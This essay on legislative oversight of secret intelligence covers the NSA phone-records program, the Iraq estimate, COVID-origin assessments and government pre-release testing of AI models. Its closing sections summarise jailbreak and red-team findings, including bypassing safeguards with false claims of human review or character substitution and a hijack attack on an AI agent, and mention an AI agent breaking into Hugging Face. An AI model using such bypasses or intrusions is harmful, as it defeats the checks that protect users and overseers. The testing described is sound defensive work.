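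On May 26, 2011, as the Senate prepared to extend the law, Wyden told colleagues that Americans would be "stunned" and "angry" when they learned how their government had secretly interpreted it. Udall gave a similar warning. Neither explained the interpretation, and the Senate voted 72 to 23 for the extension.

The public learned what they meant in June 2013, when the *Guardian* published a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Section 215 had never authorized the program, and Congress ended it soon afterwards. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reviewed the program with access to classified material and found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The program's defenders had argued otherwise, saying that exposure would deprive the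 country of an important tool against terrorism.

The two senators were right, but in 2011 a citizen could not have known whether they were exaggerating, because any hint specific enough to convince the public would have revealed the secret. Other senators could judge the warning better, because the Justice Department had sent Congress a classified paper describing the program and the Senate committee let all senators read it. The House committee offered briefings but did not circulate the 2011 paper to the rest of the House.

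### The Iraq estimate that few senators read

Most senators did not read a secret report on Iraq's weapons that was available to them before the 2002 vote to authorize war. In September of that year, Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by all the intelligence agencies, of Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs. They received it on October 1, ten days before the Senate authorized war by 77 votes to 23. Congressional aides responsible for guarding the copies told the *Washington Post* in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary of the document, which was more than 90 pages long.

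The full text described serious disagreements. The State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence made a compelling case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Energy Department specialists thought some aluminum tubes, an important part of that case, were probably not for enriching uranium. The classified summary mentioned these dissents, but the public version released on October 4 left out the agencies' names and many caveats. Bob Graham, the committee's chairman, read the estimate and voted against the war.

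Senators had to go to a secure room to read the estimate, most without a cleared aide to help, and many had probably already decided how to vote. Critics often blame negligence, but a diligent reader would still have come away with the main error. The full estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion. In 2004 the committee concluded that most of the major judgments either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. A senator would have needed the raw reports and weeks of expert help to discover this in 2002.

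### Ways to make a secret public

A member of Congress can legally read a secret aloud in the chamber because the Constitution protects members from prosecution, providing that nobody may question them "in any other Place" for their speeches and debates in Congress. In June 1971, Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to put the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee he chaired. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the clause protected Gravel and his aides for their work on that hearing. By five votes to four, it refused to extend the protection to his arrangement with a private publisher.

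The protection applies only against outsiders, so a senator's colleagues can still censure them, remove them from a committee or, with a two-thirds vote, expel them. Agencies may also become more reluctant to brief them. Udall was more willing to take these risks after losing his seat. In December 2014, in his last weeks as a senator, he described on the Senate floor the conclusions of a classified CIA review of the agency's interrogation program, and he suffered no formal punishment. A member with years left in office risks more, and also has to be confident that the disclosure won't get someone killed.

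The Senate has had a collective procedure since it created its intelligence committee in 1976:

1. A majority of the committee votes that disclosure would serve the public interest.
2. The president has five days to object personally and in writing.
3. If the president objects, the committee can refer the question to the full Senate.
4. The Senate debates in closed session and votes on whether to release the information.

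The Senate has never used this procedure to publish a secret over a president's objection. Wyden and Udall could not have started it without a committee majority, and the committee's leaders supported the phone records program. The House committee first used a similar rule in 2018, to release a Republican memo criticizing the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser. President Trump approved the release, so the House never had to decide whether to overrule him.

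Members usually press the executive branch to declassify information. Before the Iraq vote, it took Graham days to get the CIA to release a letter stating that Iraq seemed unlikely, for the moment, to attack the United States with such weapons unless provoked. In April 2014 the Senate committee voted to seek release of the summary of its report on CIA interrogations, then spent eight months arguing with officials over redactions. Congress can also require declassification by law, as it did in 2023 for intelligence on the origin of COVID-19. These methods are safer for members than reading a secret aloud, but they usually give the agency that holds the secret a large say in what is released.

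### Patrols and fire alarms

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz offered an explanation for why Congress seems to pay so little attention to what agencies do. They distinguished "police patrol" oversight, in which a committee examines a sample of an agency's work looking for trouble, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which Congress gives citizens and interest groups ways to learn about an agency's decisions, complain and sue, and steps in when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer alarms because patrols take time and mostly find nothing wrong, whereas a complaint comes from a voter who will be grateful for help.

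Outside groups cannot raise an alarm about activity that is hidden from them. People whose calls the NSA intercepted in 2003 did not know it, so they did not write to their senators. Suspicion was not enough to sue either. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a later surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not show that the government had intercepted, or was about to intercept, their communications.

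Without alarms, Congress has to rely on patrols, and members have little incentive to do them well when they cannot tell voters what they found. Federal law provides a partial substitute by letting intelligence employees take urgent concerns to the intelligence committees through an inspector general. But these concerns go to the same few members, who must keep the same secrets. Leaks set off the public disputes over both NSA programs, but leaks are a poor alarm system because the leaker alone decides what to reveal and may reveal much that should have stayed secret.

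AI companies and the government kept the recent encryption discoveries within a similarly small circle. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes private talks that began in the summer, months before the December warning, and mentions no briefing of Congress. It also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, a practice VandeHei compares to a secret regulatory regime. The companies know about those decisions and could complain to legislators, but banks and hospitals with an interest in stricter or looser treatment mostly could not, because they did not know the decisions had been made.

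### The British committee

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from the two houses of Parliament. It has its own staff, and its members can work on the same secret evidence and write reports together, so none of them has to judge a program alone, as Rockefeller did. When the committee removes a passage for security reasons, it prints asterisks in its place, so readers at least know that something is missing.

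The British prime minister has more control over Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee than a US president has over the intelligence committees in Congress. The prime minister nominates the committee's members, although Parliament can reject them. The prime minister can also keep material out of the committee's reports after consulting it, and Parliament has no procedure like the Senate's for overruling that decision. Ministers can refuse the committee information on certain grounds. In 2018 the committee ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees because the government would not let it freely question officers who had been involved. It sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but he did not clear it for publication until after the December election, and Parliament did not have a new committee in place to publish it until July 2020.

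Congress has stronger formal powers to disclose secrets, but the British committee probably publishes more regularly because reporting is part of its job. Neither gives the public a reliable way to hear from a member who disagrees with the official account.

### Briefings on AI

AI raises the same difficulties, except that some of the secrets belong to companies. In June 2026 Anthropic gave Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chair of the House Homeland Security Committee, a closed-door demonstration of Mythos, a model whose access it tightly limited. The News International's *'It's scary': US congressman reacts to Anthropic's powerful AI model* (2026) relays his account from Punchbowl News that Mythos, on the company's instructions, found a weakness in banking software and used it to take money out of accounts. It then repaired the weakness. Garbarino called this "scary" and, according to Raw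 Story's *GOP rep terrified after 'closed-door demo' of new tech* (2026), thought most colleagues did not grasp the implications.

Garbarino was free to describe what he saw, which a member can't do after a classified briefing. But the company chose the demonstration, and one success doesn't show how often the model fails or whether competing models could do the same.

At an open hearing on June 11, Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. An unnamed official later confirmed to the Associated Press that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours during a test, but said this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified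 US government systems, official says*).

The discrepancy matters because finding a flaw in a system is very different from breaking into it. If Warner was repeating a briefing from memory, he could easily have confused the two. The official had an interest in making the government's systems sound safer. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. A longer version of the Associated Press story cites a letter from more than 100 cybersecurity experts and business leaders, who told the government that Mythos was "quite good" at finding and exploiting software flaws but not uniquely so. They could make this comparison because they had used other models themselves.

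In September 2026, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer asked for a classified briefing on AI for all senators. He had arranged an earlier one in July 2023. *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026) reports that he wanted officials to explain how they test powerful models before release, how they keep advanced chips from China, and how they would defend hospitals and power grids from AI-enabled attacks. He complained that the administration had not published its testing framework, and said Congress might need to act if the administration did not. A classified briefing could help senators write legislation, but they could not use the secret parts to explain to voters why it was needed.

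Bernie Sanders tried a different kind of briefing the same month. In *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, Curi (2026) first reported a bipartisan meeting on the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. In *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, Stan (2026) listed the planned speakers as the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Max Tegmark, and Ajeya Cotra, an investigator of an OpenAI agent's July break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. The meeting was private but drew on outside experts, so senators could presumably make public use of what they learned, but the experts presumably could not tell them what the government's secret tests had found.

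Legislators who want to act in public do best when they can cite what the public already knows. In November, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds publicly pressed Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to deploy defensive AI tools and regulate autonomous agents. *US cyber defenses 'not keeping pace' with AI-enabled threats* (Cirrone, 2026) reports that they cited AI-driven attacks on software and disruption at banks. The next day, 26 House members, including seven Republicans, announced a caucus on AI safety. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) describes plans for developers, independent experts and officials to brief the members and help them develop legislation. As an informal group, the caucus cannot compel anyone to testify.

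Congressional committees can compel testimony. A House Homeland Security subcommittee scheduled an open hearing on AI and encryption for December 10, 2026. The preliminary witness list in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Not If, But When* named two security company executives, the head of an industry coalition and a fellow at the AI Now Institute, a research group. It included nobody from the NSA or from the AI companies that had found the weaknesses.

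## Secret intelligence on the origin of COVID-19 and the 2023 declassification law

In March 2023 Congress ordered the Director of National Intelligence to declassify information on possible links between the Wuhan Institute of Virology, a Chinese laboratory that studied coronaviruses, and the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. By then US intelligence agencies had spent about three years investigating how the first person caught the virus. Some thought it came from an animal, while others suspected a laboratory-associated incident, a term that covers accidents during experiments and infections while collecting samples. The agencies had published their conclusions and some of their reasoning, but hardly any of their secret evidence.

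### How agencies write an assessment

The agencies' most authoritative product is the National Intelligence Estimate, the kind of document that few senators read before the Iraq vote. The CIA's *2007 Iran Nuclear Intentions*, a case study of a later estimate, includes the official description of the process. A senior officer sets the questions and the schedule. One or more analysts write a draft, and colleagues at the National Intelligence Council criticize it. Representatives of the agencies then go through the text line by line, discuss the sources with the people who collected the intelligence, and give each main judgment a level of confidence:

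- High confidence generally means that the information is very good, or that the question allows a solid answer. The judgment can still be wrong.
- Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but is not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher rating.
- Low confidence means that the information is questionable or fragmentary, or that the analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

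Confidence is different from likelihood. If two analysts both put the chance of an event at 60%, one after hearing from a dozen well-placed sources and the other after hearing a rumor, the first should have more confidence in that estimate. "Low confidence" therefore doesn't mean "unlikely". *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives likelihood its own scale, on which "likely" means 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%.

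To avoid confusion, those standards forbid writers to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. But in the agencies' 2021 review of the origin of COVID-19, several assessed "with low confidence" that the first infection was "most likely" natural. "Most likely" also isn't on the official scale. An analyst could use it at 51% or at 90%, because it means only that one explanation is more probable than the other.

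Confidence levels may not mean the same thing across agencies. An internal paper by the National Intelligence University (2024), written in 2019 and released five years later, found that agencies mostly agreed on the three labels but not on the criteria for assigning them. All gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether someone might be deceiving them.

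The Iran case shows how badly outsiders can misread a conclusion written for specialists. In December 2007, President Bush released the main judgments of a secret intelligence estimate, which opened by stating with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in 2003. Specialists knew that making nuclear material takes longer than designing the weapon, and that Iran was still enriching uranium. Most public debate was about the opening clause, and Bush later noted that foreign support for new sanctions had faded.

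### Where each agency stood

In May 2021 President Biden gave the intelligence agencies 90 days to review the origin of COVID-19. They published their main conclusions on August 27, and ODNI released a fuller version on October 29 (ODNI 2021). Agencies have publicly changed their positions twice since then.

| Most likely origin | 2021 review | June 2023 report | After the CIA's change in January 2025 |
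|---|---|---|---|
| Natural contact with an infected animal | National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies, low confidence | National Intelligence Council and four unnamed agencies | No announced change |
| Laboratory-associated incident | One agency, later identified as the FBI, moderate confidence | FBI and Energy Department | FBI, Energy Department and CIA |
| Undecided | Three unnamed agencies | CIA and one unnamed agency | One unnamed agency |

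The Energy Department's change became public in February 2023, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the department now favored a laboratory origin with low confidence. The newspaper attributed the change to new intelligence but could not say what it was. The department oversees national laboratories with considerable biological expertise, so its opinion carried some weight. But according to ODNI (2023), the council and four agencies still favored a natural origin when the joint analysis was updated the following month, so either the new intelligence did not persuade them or they had not seen it.

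The CIA announced its change in January 2025, days after John Ratcliffe became its director. According to Free Malaysia Today's *German spy agency concludes Covid virus likely leaked from lab* (2025), a spokesman said that the agency had low confidence in a laboratory origin and that both explanations remained plausible. Ratcliffe had publicly argued for a laboratory origin before taking the job, which made the timing look political. News reports at the time said that the analysis had begun under the previous director and had reconsidered only existing evidence, but outsiders could check neither this account nor the suspicion of a political motive.

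### What the split told outsiders

Outsiders could not see the evidence, but ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021), the fuller version of the 2021 review, described it and how analysts assessed it. In June 2021, analysts from across the agencies spent two days checking each intelligence report against both the natural-origin and laboratory explanations. They found most of the reports consistent with both and judged the others not credible. Before drafting, they also held a debate in which teams tried to build the strongest case for each explanation.

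This explains how agencies could read the same files and disagree. Evidence changes the odds between two explanations according to how much better one of them predicts it:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if the virus came from a laboratory ÷ chance of seeing it if the virus came from an animal)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agency initially thinks a laboratory origin is 60% likely and another thinks it is 40% likely. If a report is equally probable under both explanations, the fraction is 1 and neither agency changes its estimate. They then publish opposite verdicts after reading identical evidence. The real fraction need not have been exactly 1, because a report can be consistent with both explanations and still fit one better. But the agencies also attributed their differences largely to how they weighed intelligence reports, scientific papers and the gaps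 in each. Outsiders could reasonably infer that no agency had decisive secret proof in 2021.

Counting agencies was much less informative. Four agencies that reason from the same files do not reach four independent judgments, and they may differ greatly in how many virologists they employ. In 2023 ODNI added that the FBI and the Energy Department favored a laboratory origin "for different reasons". Their combined case was stronger than either alone if each accepted the other's reasons, but weaker if each had rejected them. ODNI did not publish the reasons, so a reader could not tell which was true.

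The agencies' points of agreement were probably the most useful part. In 2021 they all judged that China had not developed the virus as a weapon, and that Chinese officials probably did not know of it before the outbreak. Most also thought, with low confidence, that nobody had genetically engineered it. Some people had confidently claimed otherwise in public, but the agencies had good reasons to look for evidence for those claims and had not found it.

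The council also put the draft through four rounds of outside review. This could have reassured readers, but the published annex doesn't name the reviewers or describe what they saw. It lists only two of their comments, to emphasize points of agreement and define more terms.

### Scientists who said officials left out their analysis

The published split between agencies also did not show disagreements within them. In December 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that three scientists at the National Center for Medical Intelligence, part of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had concluded that the virus had been manipulated in a laboratory. Their parent agency disagreed, and officials did not include their analysis in the 2021 review. Jason Bannan, a former senior FBI scientist, told the newspaper that he had expected the White House to invite the FBI to the president's briefing because it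 was the agency most confident in its conclusion.

ODNI answered that it does not usually bring individual agencies to such briefings and that officials had represented the differing views fairly. This is a reasonable answer to Bannan, because the review set out the FBI's position at some length, but a poor one to the three scientists. The review says that most analysts did not think the virus was engineered and that two agencies found the evidence insufficient. A reader would not guess from this that some government scientists had concluded it was engineered.

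The Defense Intelligence Agency may have had good grounds for rejecting the scientists' work, since agencies have to reject weak analysis, but outsiders can't judge the decision without seeing the analysis. The virus's genome had been public since January 2020, so to the extent that the scientists relied on it, they could have published their argument without exposing any spy or intercepted message. Other virologists could then have tested it.

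Analysts who think colleagues have handled evidence unfairly can complain within their own agency and then to an ombuds at ODNI. The ombuds works confidentially, which protects the analyst but normally keeps the complaint from the public. Some complaints reach Congress instead. In September 2023, two Republican committee chairs in the House said a CIA officer had told them that the agency offered six analysts money to abandon a laboratory-origin conclusion. The CIA replied that it does not pay analysts to reach particular conclusions. Neither side published records that would let others check these claims.

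In June 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, released documents that she said showed Fauci had influenced the agencies' assessments of COVID-19's origin (IANS, *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified documents alleging Fauci influenced Covid origin assessments*, 2026). Fauci had ridiculed a similar accusation at a House hearing in 2024. His institute had helped fund research at the Wuhan laboratory, so he was an obvious expert to consult but also had a stake in the answer. Evidence that analysts spoke to him would not by itself show that he changed any agency's conclusion.

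### The COVID-19 Origin Act

Republican Senators Josh Hawley and Mike Braun sponsored the bill. The Senate passed it unanimously on March 1, 2023, and the House passed it 419 to 0 on March 10 (Becker's Hospital Review, *US to declassify COVID-19 origins information*). Biden signed it on March 20.

U.S. Congress' *COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023* (2023) gave the Director of National Intelligence 90 days to declassify "any and all information" relating to potential links between the Wuhan Institute and the pandemic. This included the institute's work with the Chinese military, its coronavirus research, and details about any researchers who fell ill in autumn 2019. The director also had to give Congress an unclassified report containing all of this information, with only the redactions the director considered necessary to protect sources and methods.

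Biden claimed a wider exception when he signed the bill, one that could cover much more than sources and methods. In *Statement on Signing the COVID-19 Origin Act of 2023* (Biden, 2023), he promised to release as much as possible, consistent with his constitutional authority to withhold information whose disclosure would harm national security.

ODNI published its report on June 23, five days after the deadline. Three of the report's nine numbered pages are a glossary. The agencies wrote a new summary instead of releasing their original documents with redactions, and put other information in a classified annex. They said the annex had to stay secret to protect sources and methods, and that its contents were consistent with the public part, but outsiders could not check either claim.

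The section on sick researchers is the easiest to compare with the law, because Congress listed exactly what it wanted to know about each of them:

| Required for each researcher | What the public report gave |
|---|---|
| Name | No names |
| Symptoms | A general account: mild illness resembling colds or allergies, with some symptoms consistent with COVID-19 and others not typical of it |
| Date the symptoms began | "Fall 2019" |
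| Role at the institute | No individual roles |
| Involvement in coronavirus research | Some had studied animal respiratory viruses; the agencies could not confirm whether any had handled live viruses before falling ill |
| Hospital visits | No sign of a hospital stay for symptoms consistent with COVID-19; one possible stay for a non-respiratory condition |
| Other signs of serious illness | None described |

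U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group that investigates the pandemic's origins, complained in *Report shows U.S. intelligence on the Wuhan Institute of Virology is thin* that the intelligence report neither named the researchers nor described their symptoms. The group was right about the names but overstated the second point, since the agencies described symptoms, though not for each researcher.

The best defense of the omissions is that names and dates might have revealed how the agencies got them, for instance from an informant or an intercepted message. The law let the director decide what to withhold for that reason and provided for no outside reviewer or appeal. News reports had already named three researchers that month, and at least one of them denied having been ill. Officials may also have had the decent motive of not confirming accusations against people who perhaps had only a cold,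 but the law made no exception for that.

Taken literally, the law required ODNI to declassify everything on the subject and allowed redactions only in the report. A short summary with a secret annex looks more like what an agency would have chosen to publish without the law. Based on the public record, ODNI probably did not do all that the law required. The annex could change that judgment only if it shows that almost all the missing material would have endangered a source or method if published.

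The law still produced some new information. The agencies said that some of the sick researchers had confirmed illnesses unrelated to COVID-19 and that the episode supported neither explanation, although earlier news reports had made it sound like strong evidence. They disclosed that researchers had done experiments on SARS-like coronaviruses at only the second of four biosafety levels, despite warnings. They also said they had no evidence that the laboratory held the virus or a close ancestor before the pandemic. These findings are more useful than the tally of agencies because another investigator could look for evidence against them.

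The declassified report did not end the argument over the origin of COVID-19. Pearson (2023), in *US Declassifies COVID-19 Origins Report*, reported that the chairs of two House committees thought it lent credence to a laboratory origin. Fortune's *Declassified report shows COVID-19 origins remain a mystery* (2023) emphasized that none of the released intelligence definitively pointed to a laboratory origin. Both descriptions were defensible because weak evidence can make an explanation more plausible without establishing it.

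In late 2026, people were still arguing about whether ODNI could release more. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reports that a retired officer who had helped review the intelligence disputed ODNI's claim that it could not release more. He said the reports remained readable after redaction. If he is right, the agencies could have released redacted originals, as the law seemed to expect. The article comes from the newsroom of U.S. Right to Know, which has campaigned for disclosure, and the officer has separately alleged that officials suppressed laboratory-leak findings. However, he had seen the documents, which most people who argue about them have not.

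### Germany's secret estimate

Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, reached a stronger conclusion in 2020 and kept it secret for more than four years. On March 12, 2025, the newspapers *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Die Zeit* reported that the BND had put the likelihood of a laboratory accident at 80% to 95%. The BND had collected material from the Wuhan Institute in an operation code-named "Saaremaa" and combined it with public information. According to the newspapers, the evidence showed risky experiments and many breaches of safety rules. *COVID pandemic likely unleashed by lab mishap* (Jones, 2025) summarizes their reports.

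That estimate can't be compared directly with the CIA's "low confidence", though it sounds much firmer. The Germans gave a likelihood, with no confidence level reported in the newspapers, while the CIA gave a confidence level but no numerical likelihood. The German range also matches the American band for "very likely", so the Germans may have translated a phrase into numbers rather than calculated them.

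Very few people could question the estimate. The BND gave it to Angela Merkel's chancellery, and Merkel has denied withholding important information from the public. DocCheck's *BND-Akte*, a German account, relays reports that the service's head also told the next chancellor, Olaf Scholz, soon after the 2021 change of government, but that the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services did not hear of it. The government said it does not comment publicly on intelligence matters.

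In December 2024 the chancellery asked outside scientists to examine the BND's work. They included the virologist Christian Drosten and Lars Schaade, head of Germany's public health institute. After the story broke, Drosten told reporters that the compiled information had impressed him but that he could not see its original sources. According to Deutsche Welle's Chinese service (2025), he said that this alone kept him from making a scientific judgment, and that other scientists could check the analysis only if all the raw data became public.

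This was a better outside review than the one by the Americans' unnamed panel, because the public learned who some of the reviewers were and one of them explained what he had not seen. It was still a weak check on the estimate. A virologist can say whether a described experiment is dangerous, but can't tell whether a document from Wuhan is genuine or whether the BND left out others that supported the opposite conclusion. The answers to those questions were crucial because the estimate relied partly on secretly obtained material.

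Other scientists reacted very differently to the document, which none of them had read. Fabian Leendertz, who had taken part in a WHO investigation in 2021, said in the Helmholtz Institute for One Health's *Fabian Leendertz on the current reporting* that experts first had to examine any new data. Alina Chan, a biologist who had co-written a book on a possible laboratory leak, thought the verdict made that explanation more credible, according to Table.Media's *The German intelligence report gives the lab leak hypothesis a big boost*. Chan's response is not unreasonable, since a competent agency's opinion is some evidence even when its files are closed. But the strength of that evidence depends on how competent the agency was in this case, which nobody outside could check.

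Outsiders also risk counting the same evidence twice. The BND reportedly shared its estimate with the CIA in autumn 2024, a few months before the CIA announced that it had changed its view. The CIA may have reached that view independently, or the German material may have influenced it. If it did, an outsider who treats the two assessments as independent will be more confident than the evidence justifies.

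### What governments did not give the WHO

The WHO set up an international panel of 27 experts in 2021, partly to assess where the virus came from. The panel's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (WHO, June 2025) found that the available scientific evidence best supported an animal origin. The panel could neither rule out nor confirm a laboratory accident, because it had not received much of the information it needed and had no original raw data from any source. Three members, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked not to be listed as authors, as did a fourth who resigned two weeks before publication.

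WHO (2025) listed what China had not shared: hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and information about work and safety at the city's laboratories. The panel had also asked for the laboratory staff's health records, and it wanted Germany and the United States to share the data behind their governments' reports. CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring* quotes the WHO's head as saying that neither the WHO nor the panel had seen the intelligence reports or their underlying data.

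The panel did assess the published versions. Its chair, Marietjie Venter, called the information in them "very speculative" and not backed by science, according to Health Policy Watch's *Animal source most likely origin of SARS-CoV2 but findings inconclusive*. That may fairly describe what governments released, but Venter could not know whether the secret evidence was better. Drosten, one of the panel's authors, had also examined the BND's findings for the German government, so he knew something about the secret material that his own panel had requested and not received.

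Of the items the WHO was missing, the American and German governments held assessments and intelligence about events in Wuhan, and China held the patient samples, laboratory records and market data that could show what happened there. Releasing the American and German files would help outsiders evaluate the agencies' work, but it probably would not establish the virus's origin. The American agencies judged in 2021 that a conclusive answer would most likely require China's cooperation.

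## Government testing of AI models before release

Government testers of AI models, like the WHO's COVID-19 panel, depend on the holder of the secret, here the company that built the model. But AI companies have usually let them examine the model itself. The two main testing bodies are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and Britain's AI Security Institute. Their governments announced them in November 2023 as "AI safety institutes" and renamed them in 2025. Staff at both check whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, and how easily a user could get around the safeguards against this.

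### How a test works

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first American testing agreements in August 2024, promising access to major new models before and after release. MeriTalk reports that CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, dated May 5, 2026. The announcement does not specify how long testers get or the rules for publishing their results.

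These agreements are voluntary, so a company can decline to submit a model for testing. Anthropic let the British institute test its Fable 5 model before releasing it in June 2026. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' newest models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

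The company then supplies the model, often in more than one version. The finished product refuses many dangerous questions, so testing it alone reveals little about what dangerous information the model can provide. NIST says that developers therefore "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers can use these versions to find out what a thief, or a user who defeated the safeguards, could get from the model, and use the finished version to find out how hard the safeguards are to defeat.

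Testers ask the model questions with known answers, for instance about laboratory procedures. They also give it tools and a task, such as finding a flaw in a practice computer system, and count how often it succeeds. Specialists hold long conversations with it to see whether it could help a novice past the difficult steps. Others try to "jailbreak" the finished product, or get around its safeguards with unusual prompts. Testers usually run the same tests on older models, because the government mainly wants to know what the new one adds.

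The May 2026 agreements also allow testing in classified settings, where testers can ask questions whose answers are secret. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and they give CAISI regular feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

Government testing usually has to fit into a few weeks, because companies want to release their models. Even if testers find nothing in that time, an attacker with a year might still find something.

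The company gets the results first, and its repairs are the clearest public evidence that testing helps. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the model could have impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) describes similar work with Anthropic, in which testers got past safeguards by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed a request, or by substituting characters. Anthropic fixed those weaknesses too. But the companies chose which cases to publicize, so these cases don't show how often a company receives a warning and releases the model anyway.

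CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, but had published only a few reports. Some of those reports covered Chinese models that anyone could already use, such as DeepSeek. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, CAISI concluded that DeepSeek underperformed in accuracy, security and cost.

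The British institute has sometimes published results without naming the model. It reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that its testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined. They needed more than seven hours to find a jailbreak for biological questions in one model, compared with about ten minutes for a model released six months earlier. The public can learn from this that some safeguards are getting better, but a hospital choosing between two products can't tell which one has the better safeguards.

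### What a joint report added in 2024

In late 2024 the two institutes published joint reports on two models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The first report is useful to compare with what Anthropic had already written about the same tests.

Anthropic released the model on October 22, 2024. The company said in its announcement that both institutes had tested the model beforehand, but it did not give their results. Anthropic also said that its own evaluation for catastrophic risks had found that the model needed only the company's second level of protection.

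The institutes published their report four weeks later. On 40 public hacking challenges, the American testers found that the new model solved 32.5%, slightly fewer than the 35% solved by the best older model. The British testers used their own mix of public and private challenges. At the level they called "apprentice", the new model solved 36% and the best older model 29%. The institutes therefore reached different conclusions about whether the new model was the best at hacking, which is a good reason to have more than one tester.

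The company's results on safeguards were worse. When the American testers tried publicly known jailbreaks, the model in most cases answered requests it should have refused. The British testers, who also used their own methods, found they could routinely get past the safeguards.

Anthropic's announcement did not contradict any of this. If a model can provide little dangerous information, defeating its safeguards does little harm, and the company had judged that this model was not dangerous enough to need stronger protection. The institutes also cautioned that they had limited time and had tested one version of the safeguards. But people who read only the announcement would probably have found the government tests reassuring, and would not have guessed that the testers usually defeated the safeguards.

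### When both sides have secrets

Testing what a model knows about nuclear weapons is harder because the government can't tell the company what the right answers are. Anthropic began working with the NNSA, the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, in April 2024. The company put a version of its Claude model into a Top Secret computing environment, where the agency's specialists could question it about weapons and judge the answers.

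Much of what those specialists know is Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets. If the model answers a question about weapon design correctly, a specialist can't tell Anthropic's engineers so, because that would confirm the secret. The engineers have to accept a more general verdict. Anthropic, for its part, did not want to give a government agency its users' private conversations.

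Anthropic and the NNSA found a partial solution in 2025, when they built a classifier, a smaller AI system that screens conversations for danger. The NNSA listed signs that distinguish worrying questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. An Anthropic official told *Wired* that the list was controlled but not classified, so the company's engineers could use it. They tested the classifier on a few hundred invented prompts, not real conversations. It caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones.

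The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because even with no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could have been as high as about 1%. In a product with millions of users, that would affect a great many conversations. Anthropic did find false alarms once the classifier was in use, some of them in conversations about events in the Middle East.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, raised a more basic objection in *Wired*. If the model had never learned sensitive nuclear information, its failure to produce any would not show that the testers had asked the right questions. Khlaaf thought such an inconclusive result was a poor basis for a classifier. This is a fair criticism of the classifier, though the public would still benefit if the model knew no nuclear secrets. Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published what the model could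 answer, so outsiders don't know whether it knew any.

### The report behind the Fable 5 directive

By 2026 officials were paying much more attention to AI models' hacking ability. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order signed on June 2, directed agencies to develop a classified process for measuring this ability. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order states that these provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing of new models.

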